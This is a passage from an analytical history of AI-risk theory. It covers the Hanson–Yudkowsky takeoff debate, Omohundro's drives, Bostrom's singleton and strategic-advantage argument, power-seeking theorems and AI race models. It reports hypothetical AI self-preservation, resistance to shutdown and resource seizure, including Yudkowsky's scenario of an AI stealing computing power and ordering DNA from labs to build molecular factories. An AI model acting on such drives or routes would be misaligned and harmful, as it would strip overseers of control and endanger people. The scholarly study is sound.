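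Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's pile is a good warning against extrapolating from a curve, so it weakens Hanson's forecast. But it doesn't support a different forecast, because Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate when the pile would become critical, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood thinking well enough to do the same for AI.

### Would one project pull ahead?

Hanson opened his case in the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements secret, and plans to continue until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

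Hanson's nearest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext to a thousand computer professionals. This gave the team a long head start in what Hanson considered the most powerful invention of the century, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped them much, because useful tools also require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

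Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison. One of his own examples of a world takeover was the rise of human brains, and he thought Engelbart's tools lacked what had made brains so successful. He set out the reasoning more fully in 2013. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in thinking do not seem to become drastically harder to achieve. He combined this with his 2008 argument that an AI, unlike people, could use its gains to improve its own thinking.

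In the scenario Yudkowsky attached to this argument, the first AI to get lasting returns of this kind rewrites its software and buys or steals far more computing power. It then works out how to predict protein structures, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that deliver within 72 hours, and uses the products to build its own molecular factories. At the start, the AI depends on the existing economy for computers and laboratory work. He claims that this dependence would be brief and that nobody would interrupt the AI while it lasted.

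Hanson had asked in the debate what makes the best competitor in an industry much better than the rest. Some of the factors on his list increase the leader's advantage, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or a valuable resource that is cheap to grab and defend. Others reduce it:

- Information leaks let rivals copy the leader.
- Shared standards make copied ideas easier to use.
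- Firms that buy from each other share in each other's gains.
- Competition law may stop a few firms from winning too much.
- Firms that own large shares in each other mind less about losing.

He thought that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the beginning of life, mainly because information had become leakier.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added others, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He said he gave this most of his attention. He also named factors that other people emphasized, among them agreements to share the proceeds of risky projects and outside limits on anyone's power. He had therefore considered law, ownership and treaties, but judged that recursivity would matter more.

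Whether a fast-growing project stays far ahead depends partly on how much its rival can copy. If one project starts with a capability of 2, its rival starts with 1, and both double every month, they reach 16 and 8 after three months, and the leader is still twice as capable. If the rival also copies half of the remaining gap at the end of each month, the scores become 4 to 3, then 8 to 7, then 16 to 15. The leader grows just as fast in both cases, but copying leaves the two nearly equal. If the leader's higher capability also makes it improve faster than its rival, the gap can widen instead. A hard takeoff therefore doesn't guarantee a single winner, because the outcome also depends on how quickly improvements spread, not only on the speed Goertzel asked about.

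The two men also disagreed about what would make a winner dangerous. Hanson at first wrote as though a competitor that dominated all others would be "unfriendly" by definition. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than every other could be friendly if it had no wish to kill people or order them around, and Hanson reworded his post. Hanson saw a very unequal result as a reason to start worrying about the winner's intentions. He suggested promoting whatever would make the result less unequal, while Yudkowsky wanted to get the winner's intentions right.

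### Economic agents as unopened boxes

Near the end of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky tried to say what bothered him most. He wrote that Hanson's analyses were full of agents treated as "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", only more numerous and cheaper to run. His own argument was about what happens when somebody opens the boxes and changes the brain designs inside.

Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He found the complaint odd, since people usually accuse economists of assuming too little humanity. The agents in a simple economic model may live forever, know everything and make no mental mistakes. As a first approximation, economists cannot tell whether such agents are people or AIs. He argued that every model has to leave out nearly everything, so the question is which omissions would mislead us most. He suggested a few details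 that might matter. AIs could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. They might also trade parts of their minds, or reveal how their minds work to prove that they would keep a promise.

This is a good defence of the claim that economic models can handle unfamiliar motives and perfect reasoning. It doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, whose complaint was also about ability. He was asking what happens when agents design much better minds, and Hanson's list covers what they can do with the minds they have. An economist could add this to a model, but the model would have to track where each improvement happens and who can use it. Modelling what happens inside the agents also doesn't turn many agents into one, since every firm could redesign its own AI.

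Yudkowsky had also written that if people were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or need vastly more policing, because human cooperation relies on evolved habits. Hanson answered that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that such creatures might spend somewhat more on policing but could still sustain a global economy. He suspected that Yudkowsky feared even a takeoff spread across many AIs because of his view of selfishness. If so, Yudkowsky's fear did not depend entirely on a single machine. A population of AIs that cared nothing for people could trade with each other and still leave people with nothing.

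A commenter under the post shared this unease and doubted that people could rely on their existing property rights for long-term survival among self-modifying AIs. The doubt is reasonable. Property rights protect weak owners today because courts and police enforce them, and if machines did most of the work, there would have to be some reason to keep enforcing those rights for people who no longer contributed much.

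Despite their dispute, Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to speed up growth enormously, and both reasoned about agents who invest where returns are highest. Yudkowsky titled his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* for this reason. He wrote "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups, and he asked whether one AI "or a global population of AIs" could reach the point of explosive improvement. He and Hanson disagreed about whether the gains from improvement would stay inside the project that made them. If they do, one project can become the only agent that matters, but if they leak out or depend on inputs from everyone else, the economy remains the right unit of analysis.

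### Hanson's multipolar study

Hanson later obtained funding to study the many-agent case. George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary* includes a project description that he first wrote in May 2015 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. In it, he contrasts multipolar scenarios with "unipolar" ones, in which one actor or tight coalition dominates. He proposed to spend three years studying a multipolar scenario in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software tools. He planned to collect models of software costs and developer productivity, apply them to AI close to human ability, and publish the results.

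Hanson explained his qualifications by saying that economics mainly analyses multipolar social scenarios. He had also spent nine years writing AI software. His case suggests that people's training affects how many agents they begin their analysis with, even when they use the same theory of choice as people in other fields. He added that nobody had intentionally funded his earlier study of brain emulations, which became the book *The Age of Em*, and that he knew of nobody else who seemed inclined to take up the new study.

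Open Philanthropy did fund it. According to the foundation's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), the original grant was $264,525 over three years, and another $12,910 in July 2017 to release Hanson from teaching brought the total to $277,435. The foundation didn't think his scenario was necessarily the most likely one, but it wanted to see more scenarios analysed and hoped for a book. Its main worry was that AI might turn out to be very different from other software. In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson said he had never had support for his futurist work before. So by 2016 a major funder of AI-risk research was willing to pay for multipolar work, although one researcher's experience doesn't show how hard such funding was to get earlier.

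The book on AI as software does not seem to have appeared. A related study did, though it isn't clear that the grant paid for it. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Twenty-five ordinary features of the jobs accounted for about 55% of the variation and predicted automation in much the same way throughout the period. Two measures that experts had devised to identify vulnerable jobs added little. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* reported that Economics Letters had published the paper, which had received no media attention.

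The findings fit Hanson's assumption that automation accumulates steadily, at least up to 2019, before large language models were widely used. But the study measured how far automation had spread across jobs, not how the owners of advanced AI would compete, bargain or fight, so it left most of the multipolar question open.

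## From utility theorems to one dangerous optimizer, 2007 to 2014

Hanson used economics to describe a world of competing machines, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used much the same economics to predict how any one very capable machine would behave. Omohundro ran a company, Self-Aware Systems, that was trying to build self-improving software, and he sat on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. He argued that a very capable machine with an ordinary goal, such as winning games of chess, would defend itself and take whatever resources it could reach.

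### From self-improvement to rational behaviour

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to improve itself. A chess machine that finds a faster algorithm will play better in every later game. But if it accidentally changes its goal while rewriting its software, it will act badly by its present standards for the rest of its existence. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he concluded that such a machine would want to understand itself in detail and state its goals explicitly before changing anything. He doubted that barriers would stop it from modifying itself, since it could build a second program to make the changes it couldn't make itself.

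Omohundro next used a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He saw that the original would not persuade anyone about machines, because there is little reason to expect a system that grew out of neural networks or artificial evolution to obey a list of axioms. He therefore asked what the system would lose by breaking them. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards, and argued that a system without vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. A self-improving system would look for its vulnerabilities and repair them, so systems with very different designs would come to behave alike.

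His simplest example of a vulnerability is a circular preference. Suppose a machine prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It starts in Palo Alto with $100 and will pay a $1 fare for any move to a place it likes better. It pays to go to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto, where it arrives with $97. After 33 laps it has $1 left. Economists call this a money pump, because the ticket seller can keep pumping money out of the machine.

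This pump works only on a machine that considers each move separately. Suppose the machine knows that it will get exactly these three offers. It can foresee that if it goes to Berkeley, it will then pay to go to Palo Alto, which it likes less than San Francisco. So it stays in San Francisco, having spent $1 on something it wanted. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), describes more elaborate pumps that work even on agents with this kind of foresight, so looking ahead weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

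Omohundro attributed the pressure to be rational to other agents. Competitors in a market profit from each other's irrational habits, and so do competing species. But this pressure corrects only the mistakes that somebody is currently exploiting. He recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because evolution had not prepared it for reflective bumpers. He expected a self-improving machine to also repair weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, if doing so took few resources, so the rest of the argument can treat the machine as if it were alone.

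### Four drives

Almost everything a machine might do takes space, time, matter and usable energy. Omohundro described rational machines as devices for converting these resources into expected utility, and he derived four "drives" from this description:

- Efficiency: the machine can do more with the same resources if it improves its software and hardware.
- Self-preservation: a machine that someone has switched off wins no more chess games. It will also protect its utility function, because a future version with a different goal would stop working for the present one.
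- Acquisition: more resources allow more of whatever the machine values.
- Creativity: the machine can look for new ways to increase its utility.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called these tendencies drives because, he said, they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. A programmer could give a chess machine a goal that would not lead it to resist being switched off, but would have to do so deliberately.

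Omohundro borrowed from microeconomics both the idea of a rational agent and a textbook rule for dividing resources inside a machine. If another gigabyte of memory adds 5 units of utility in one part of the machine and 2 in another, moving a gigabyte from the second part to the first gains 3 units. The machine should keep moving memory until another gigabyte would add the same utility in either part. A firm can use the same rule to divide investment among its departments. Omohundro also named American corporations as analogues of his machines, since they have a mandate to maximize profit.

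But economists who used the same theory generally did not study the danger from a single powerful AI. *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes expected utility maximization as common ground between economics and AI, yet lists the singleton and the risk of human extinction among topics that economists had neglected.

Later writers have questioned whether a machine would want to improve itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that people's reasons to fear a more capable machine apply equally to a machine considering an upgrade, since the improved system might turn against the original's interests. Good noticed a similar difficulty in 1962.

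Whether a machine protects its goals also depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) found that an agent will keep its goals if it anticipates the effects of rewriting itself and judges them by its present utility function. If it instead judges those effects by its future utility function, it has a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy.

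### Omohundro's society of machines

Omohundro did not think one machine would inevitably dominate the others. In the 2007 talk he suggested that a weak system could protect itself from a strong one by "energy encryption". The weak system would scramble its stored energy so that using it required a key, and would throw away the key if attacked. The stronger system would then gain more from trade than from conquest.

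A month later Omohundro took questions at Stanford University. A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) transcribed his answer about malicious systems. He said the most sensible solution was a large "ecology" of intelligent agents and people, all following a constitution. AIs would have to watch other AIs, because people would be too slow. He wanted economists, psychologists and sociologists to help design the arrangement. Two years later, Self-Aware Systems (2009) described one of his talks as offering a theoretical basis for "stable peaceful societies and ecosystems".

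Omohundro, who derived the drives from utility theory, used them to describe the members of a society and considered what rules that society would need. His work, like Hutter's, is a counterexample to the claim that the theory implies a lone machine.

### Any goal, similar means

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the case for danger into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any final goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A superintelligence in this sense could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word, because "intelligence" has too many other associations.

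The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely each goal is or how easily a programmer could install it. Bostrom also allowed some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have room for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

The instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom listed five: surviving, keeping one's final goals, thinking better, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more and more resources to check its count, as long as it had no better use for them.

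Bostrom was more cautious than Omohundro about money pumps. An agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it refuses to bet or never meets a clever bookmaker, and removing every inconsistency takes effort. His argument requires only that a machine be good at planning and have a goal that resources would help it achieve. The machine need not be perfectly coherent, so objections to the money pump weaken his argument less than Omohundro's.

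Other agents appear in the article mainly as complications. A machine might change its own goals to become a trustworthy partner. If rivals have already claimed everything within reach, a late starter may have nothing to acquire. Bostrom admitted that the possibility of rival superintelligences complicated the reasons for acquiring resources in ways nobody fully understood, and that this might be an important qualification. He made his strongest claims, about perfecting technology and expanding through space without limit, for a singleton.

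### The singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a moral code that enough people enforce on each other.

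A singleton only requires that nobody outside its decision-making can overrule it, so it is not necessarily a single agent in the sense of utility theory. It may contain many people with conflicting goals, and its parliament could have the same circular majorities as the three directors choosing between plans.

Bostrom hoped that a good singleton could prevent problems that arise among many agents: arms races, a wasteful rush to colonize space, and a future in which one state or elite uses a technological lead to harm everyone else. He also warned that a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state, because no healthier state could overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. Like Good's machine under the United Nations, Bostrom's singleton is partly a remedy for conflict, whereas the machine in the paperclip story is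 the source of the danger.

### From one machine to one world power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined these ideas into a sequence that leads from one machine to control of the world. He began with how fast intelligence grows:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, which differs from Yudkowsky's measure of outcomes in bits. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does most of its own design work, so that the effort increases in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the effort, the system improves by the same amount each year and there is no explosion.

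Bostrom then compared how long this process takes with how far one project typically leads another. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. If going from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes a week, a project with a lead of even a month will finish before any other starts. If it takes ten years, several projects will probably be going through it at once.

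A project that finishes alone may gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other advantages for complete world domination. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, a commenter quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, the team would produce only an eighth as much as the world did at the time, which was about $80 trillion. The AI researcher Paul Christiano added that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought governments would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to steal everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in ability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone.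 The first commenter thought the estimate was too high, since a machine would not need most of the world's output if it could target the armies or sabotage its opponents' ability to act together.

The leader also has to use the advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not conquer the world. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks a machine would lack many of the restraints people have in this position, such as a reluctance to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it.

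Whether a machine would be equally reluctant depends on its utility function. Suppose it has 1 unit of resources and can stake it on an even chance of getting 2.2 units or nothing. If its utility equals its resources, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.1, compared with 1 for keeping what it has, so it accepts. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.74, still compared with 1, so it refuses. Both machines maximize expected utility, so Bostrom needed another assumption about the machine's goals to conclude that it would gamble for the world, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't supply one.

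### Thirty-two pages on many agents

Bostrom devoted one of his fifteen chapters to multipolar outcomes. In the edition with an afterword, that chapter fills 32 of about 320 pages. A later section on collaboration and races between projects takes up about a dozen more.

Much of the chapter is about economics. Bostrom considered a world in which machines become cheap substitutes for human workers while regulation is light and property rights are secure. Wages would fall towards the cost of running a machine, which might be less than a person needs to live on. Owners of capital would receive all the income and could become extremely rich. If digital workers could be copied freely, their population would grow until there were barely enough resources for each of them. All of this could happen even if every machine had only goals that its owner wanted.

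In the last part of the chapter, Bostrom asked whether a singleton might still form after several powers had acquired advanced AI. He considered a second technological leap, large groups of cooperating copies, and a treaty as possible routes.

He also explained that multipolar worlds are harder to analyse than a singleton, because one has to know how the agents will interact as well as what they want. This supports the view that rational-agent theory made the single-agent case easier to study. But he may have given the multipolar case less space for a different reason, since he also thought a singleton was more likely.

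### Must a capable machine be coherent?

After 2014, critics examined the coherence argument more closely. In *Coherence Arguments Do Not Entail Goal-Directed Behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every possible history in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Nobody can exploit the robot by its own standards, because losing money doesn't lower its utility. But it has no use for more resources, and it won't defend itself unless someone interferes with the twitching.

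Similarly, the machine that keeps travelling round San Francisco Bay is rational if its utility function assigns value to the trips themselves. We can predict that a machine will seek resources only if we restrict what its utility function can value. Muehlhauser and Helm had stated such a restriction in a footnote, saying that they meant a machine whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs. They assumed this kind of goal and did not derive it from coherence.

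Katja Grace, who had run the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, defended a weaker conclusion in *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2021). She argued that a machine with preferences about the world will satisfy them less well if it pursues them inconsistently, so it has a reason to become more consistent. This is a good reply for machines that already have such preferences. It does not show that anyone will build such machines, though developers have a commercial reason to, since customers want finished tasks.

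The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the axiom of completeness in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). Suppose a machine prefers a clean painting to the same painting with a scratch, but has no preference between either version and a violin. This differs from indifference, because a machine that was indifferent between the clean painting and the violin would prefer the violin to the scratched painting. The machine might swap the clean painting for the violin, then the violin for the scratched painting, and end up worse off.

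Thornley observed that the machine can prevent this by never accepting something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the clean painting, it will refuse the scratched one. It avoids the certain loss, but its preferences are still incomplete, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't apply to it. Thornley later proposed using incomplete preferences to build agents that would not resist being switched off.

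John Wentworth and David Lorell replied in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that such a machine would have a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. They modelled it as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and a veto. Suppose a committee of two is about to receive one of two equally likely offers. One would give the first member 10 units of utility and take 1 from the second, and the other would do the reverse. If the members use their vetoes, whoever would lose blocks the offer and neither gains anything. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect to gain 4.5 units. The committee then acts like a single agent that maximizes the sum of its members' utilities.

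This assumes that the members can bind themselves before they know which offer is coming. In another reply that year, Sami Petersen argued that an agent could follow a rule like Thornley's without having to complete its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell defended the single optimizer by treating it as several parties who reach an agreement.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales set out the argument in its simplest form. An agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility to avoid exploitation, and advanced AI will avoid exploitation, so advanced AI will act this way. He concluded that the argument fails, but thought the way it fails could teach people how to model such systems. The argument also depends on there being someone to exploit the agent. A machine with no rivals, or singleton, can only waste its own resources, so the pressure to be coherent should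 be weakest for a singleton and strongest in a crowded market.

### Power as a range of options

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Shah and Critch, tried to turn the informal arguments about resources and survival into a theorem. In a small decision tree that illustrates the idea, a machine first chooses between left and right. If it goes left, somebody switches it off (outcome S). If it goes right, it can then choose between outcomes A and B.

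There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 5 and 9 to the three outcomes. The machine should go left in the two where S has the highest reward, and right in the four where A or B does. The same split holds for any three different rewards. If going right led to ten outcomes instead of two, it would be the best choice in ten cases out of eleven. Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments with this kind of symmetry, where one choice leaves available equivalents of all the outcomes another offers, plus others. For any reward function, the choice with more options is optimal in at least half of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the outcomes.

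They defined the power of a position as the best result an agent could achieve from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, the average value of one such number. The position that offers a choice between A and B has a power of 2/3, the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

The result depends on counting every shuffling equally, but developers do not choose goals at random. They may have good reasons to make S the best outcome whenever a user presses the off switch. The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and training does not necessarily produce a system that maximizes its reward. Turner later warned against using the theorem to draw conclusions about trained systems.

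In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asked what choices they would favour. He found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He found no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. In his view, these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of a catastrophe.

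The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). One is that the theorems fall well short of showing what people cite them to support, that machines will permanently disempower humanity. The machine in the tree goes right in four cases out of six, but going right only requires it to stay switched on, and it might then write music or sort parcels.

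### Power over other people

In politics, power usually means power over somebody. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined it in 1957 as A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Turner's measure does not include a B, so a hermit with a well-equipped workshop has more power than a hermit with an empty one, though neither controls anyone. An official who can refuse a permit has power over the applicant but may have few options of his own. The two kinds of power often go together, because people own most of the resources that could be useful to a machine, but a tree with one decision-maker cannot represent that connection.

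Jacob Stavrianos and Turner extended the measure to several players in *Generalizing POWER to Multi-Agent Games* (2021). They define a player's power as the best average result the player could get, given the other players' strategies. In a version of matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both players choose at random, neither can average more than 1/2, so their powers add up to 1. If both always play heads, the player who wants a match can get 1 by staying with heads, and the opponent could get 1 by switching to tails. Their powers then add up to 2, even though only one player can win each round.

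Stavrianos and Turner proved that when the payoffs in a game have a fixed total, the players' powers add up to at least that total, and equal it only in a Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, one player can gain power only if others lose it. In *Misalignment-by-Default in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), Edouard Harris and Simon Suo simulated a human and an AI with unrelated goals moving around a grid. Positions that gave the AI more power tended to give the human less. This comes closer to political power, but it still measures what each player can achieve, not who makes whom do what.

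### Adding more agents

Orthogonality applies to one mind at a time, so it would hold equally for each of a thousand machines. Each would also have a reason to survive and protect its goals. But Omohundro and Bostrom both noted that a machine among other agents may gain by changing its goals. A machine that visibly comes to value revenge can make a credible threat, and one that comes to value keeping its word can make a credible promise.

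The desire for resources also survives the change, but the resulting behaviour may differ. Suppose a machine could seize a power station worth 10 units of utility to it. If the owner cannot resist, the machine gains 10. If the owner is another machine and the attacker would lose 12 units in the fight, it would end up 2 worse off and should offer a trade instead, even though its final goal is the same. People who own nothing that a machine needs and cannot inflict such losses do not get this protection, however many machines there are.

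Unlimited expansion and permanent control, by contrast, require an agent or coalition that nobody can stop. Bostrom based his case for such an agent or coalition on his claims about how fast machines would improve and how far ahead the first project would be. Neither claim follows from the utility theorem or from his two theses about goals.

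## The same tools applied to many agents, 2013 to 2017

Bostrom's case for a singleton begins with one project pulling ahead of its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which came out the year before *Superintelligence*, models how those rivals might affect each other. In the model, several teams all want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and Bostrom worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research centre that Bostrom founded. MIRI reported that Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow at MIRI. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already written about arms races and intelligence explosions. If rational-choice theory forced its users to think about a single agent, these three should have done so, but they used it to model several teams.

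### A race between teams

The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ sets how much capability matters. When it is large, skipping precautions gains a team little by comparison.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team maximizes its expected utility. A team's utility is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

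Complete safety is not an equilibrium when there are two teams, µ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both teams choose complete safety, each wins half the time and expects a utility of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.8 while the other stays completely safe, its chance of winning rises to 68% and its expected utility to 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.544.

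To find the equilibrium, suppose both teams have chosen the same s and one considers a further small cut of size ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by about ε, and winning instead of losing is worth s, so it gains εs. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which loses it ε/2. These balance when s = ½. Each team therefore takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. As in the case of the two automating firms, both teams end up worse off, since each can expect a utility of only 0.25, half of what each would get if both stayed completely safe.

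For n teams without information, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and a weak team compensates by taking more risks. In the two-team example, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3.

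If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the other team could then draw level only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. The average lead is 1/3, so the risk is again two in three. Putting other numbers into their formulas, with µ still equal to 1, gives these chances of disaster:

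| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

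Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state of ignorance, since organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The percentages mean little because nobody had measured µ or e. The directions of the effects are more useful, though they also depend on assumptions, such as that the teams' capabilities are unrelated and every team is equally hostile to every other.

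The model refutes the claim that rational-agent theory implies a single agent, since it applies expected utility and Nash equilibrium to any number of developers. It also explains why competent programmers might make a fatal mistake, which Bostrom's paperclip story left out. But the many agents in the model are all developers competing to create a single AI. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be so powerful that nothing the losers built afterwards would matter, and they cited Omohundro and Yudkowsky for the danger from the machine itself.

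A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utopia in the Fog*, argues for analysing worlds with many advanced AIs. It claims that if one agent can't become superintelligent fast enough to outcompete everyone else, then three or four can't either, so either the technology will be widespread or nobody will have it. That doesn't follow, because if the hardware is expensive enough, a handful of firms could stay ahead of everyone else without any of them beating the others.

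### Programs that read each other's code

In 2003 Yudkowsky expected skilled AI designers to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because they understood it deeply. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, he and five co-authors worked out an exact condition under which computer programs would cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents the result. The game is played only once, so nobody can build a reputation or retaliate later, but each player is a program that can read the other's source code.

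Suppose the two firms from the earlier example each submit a program that decides whether to keep the human supervisors (cooperate) or automate (defect). The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither firm could do better by submitting a different one.

In the 1980s, economists had found a simple example, which Barasz and colleagues later called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both firms submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. A firm that submits anything else will face a defector and get at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. But adding even a comment to one program's code would make the other defect, as Andrew Critch pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

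A program could instead run the opponent's code to see what it would do. But if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

FairBot avoids this by looking for a proof. It cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms for whole numbers known as Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. When FairBot meets FairBot, it might seem that each would wait for the other and both would defect. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they cooperate. According to the theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev found first, goes like this:

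1. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof of P. Anyone can check this by reading the code, so Peano arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove P.
4. FairBot searches for a proof of P, finds it and cooperates.

Barasz and colleagues proved that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in some cases even if they use different systems of logic. If the axioms are sound, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. A rival firm can therefore get at most 3 against it, so a pair of FairBots is also a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses this argument.

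FairBot's flaw is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, when defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before cooperating. PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The extra proof requires a stronger set of axioms, which includes the assumption that Peano arithmetic never contradicts itself.

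No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best possible, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program's code. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector, and PrudentBot would not.

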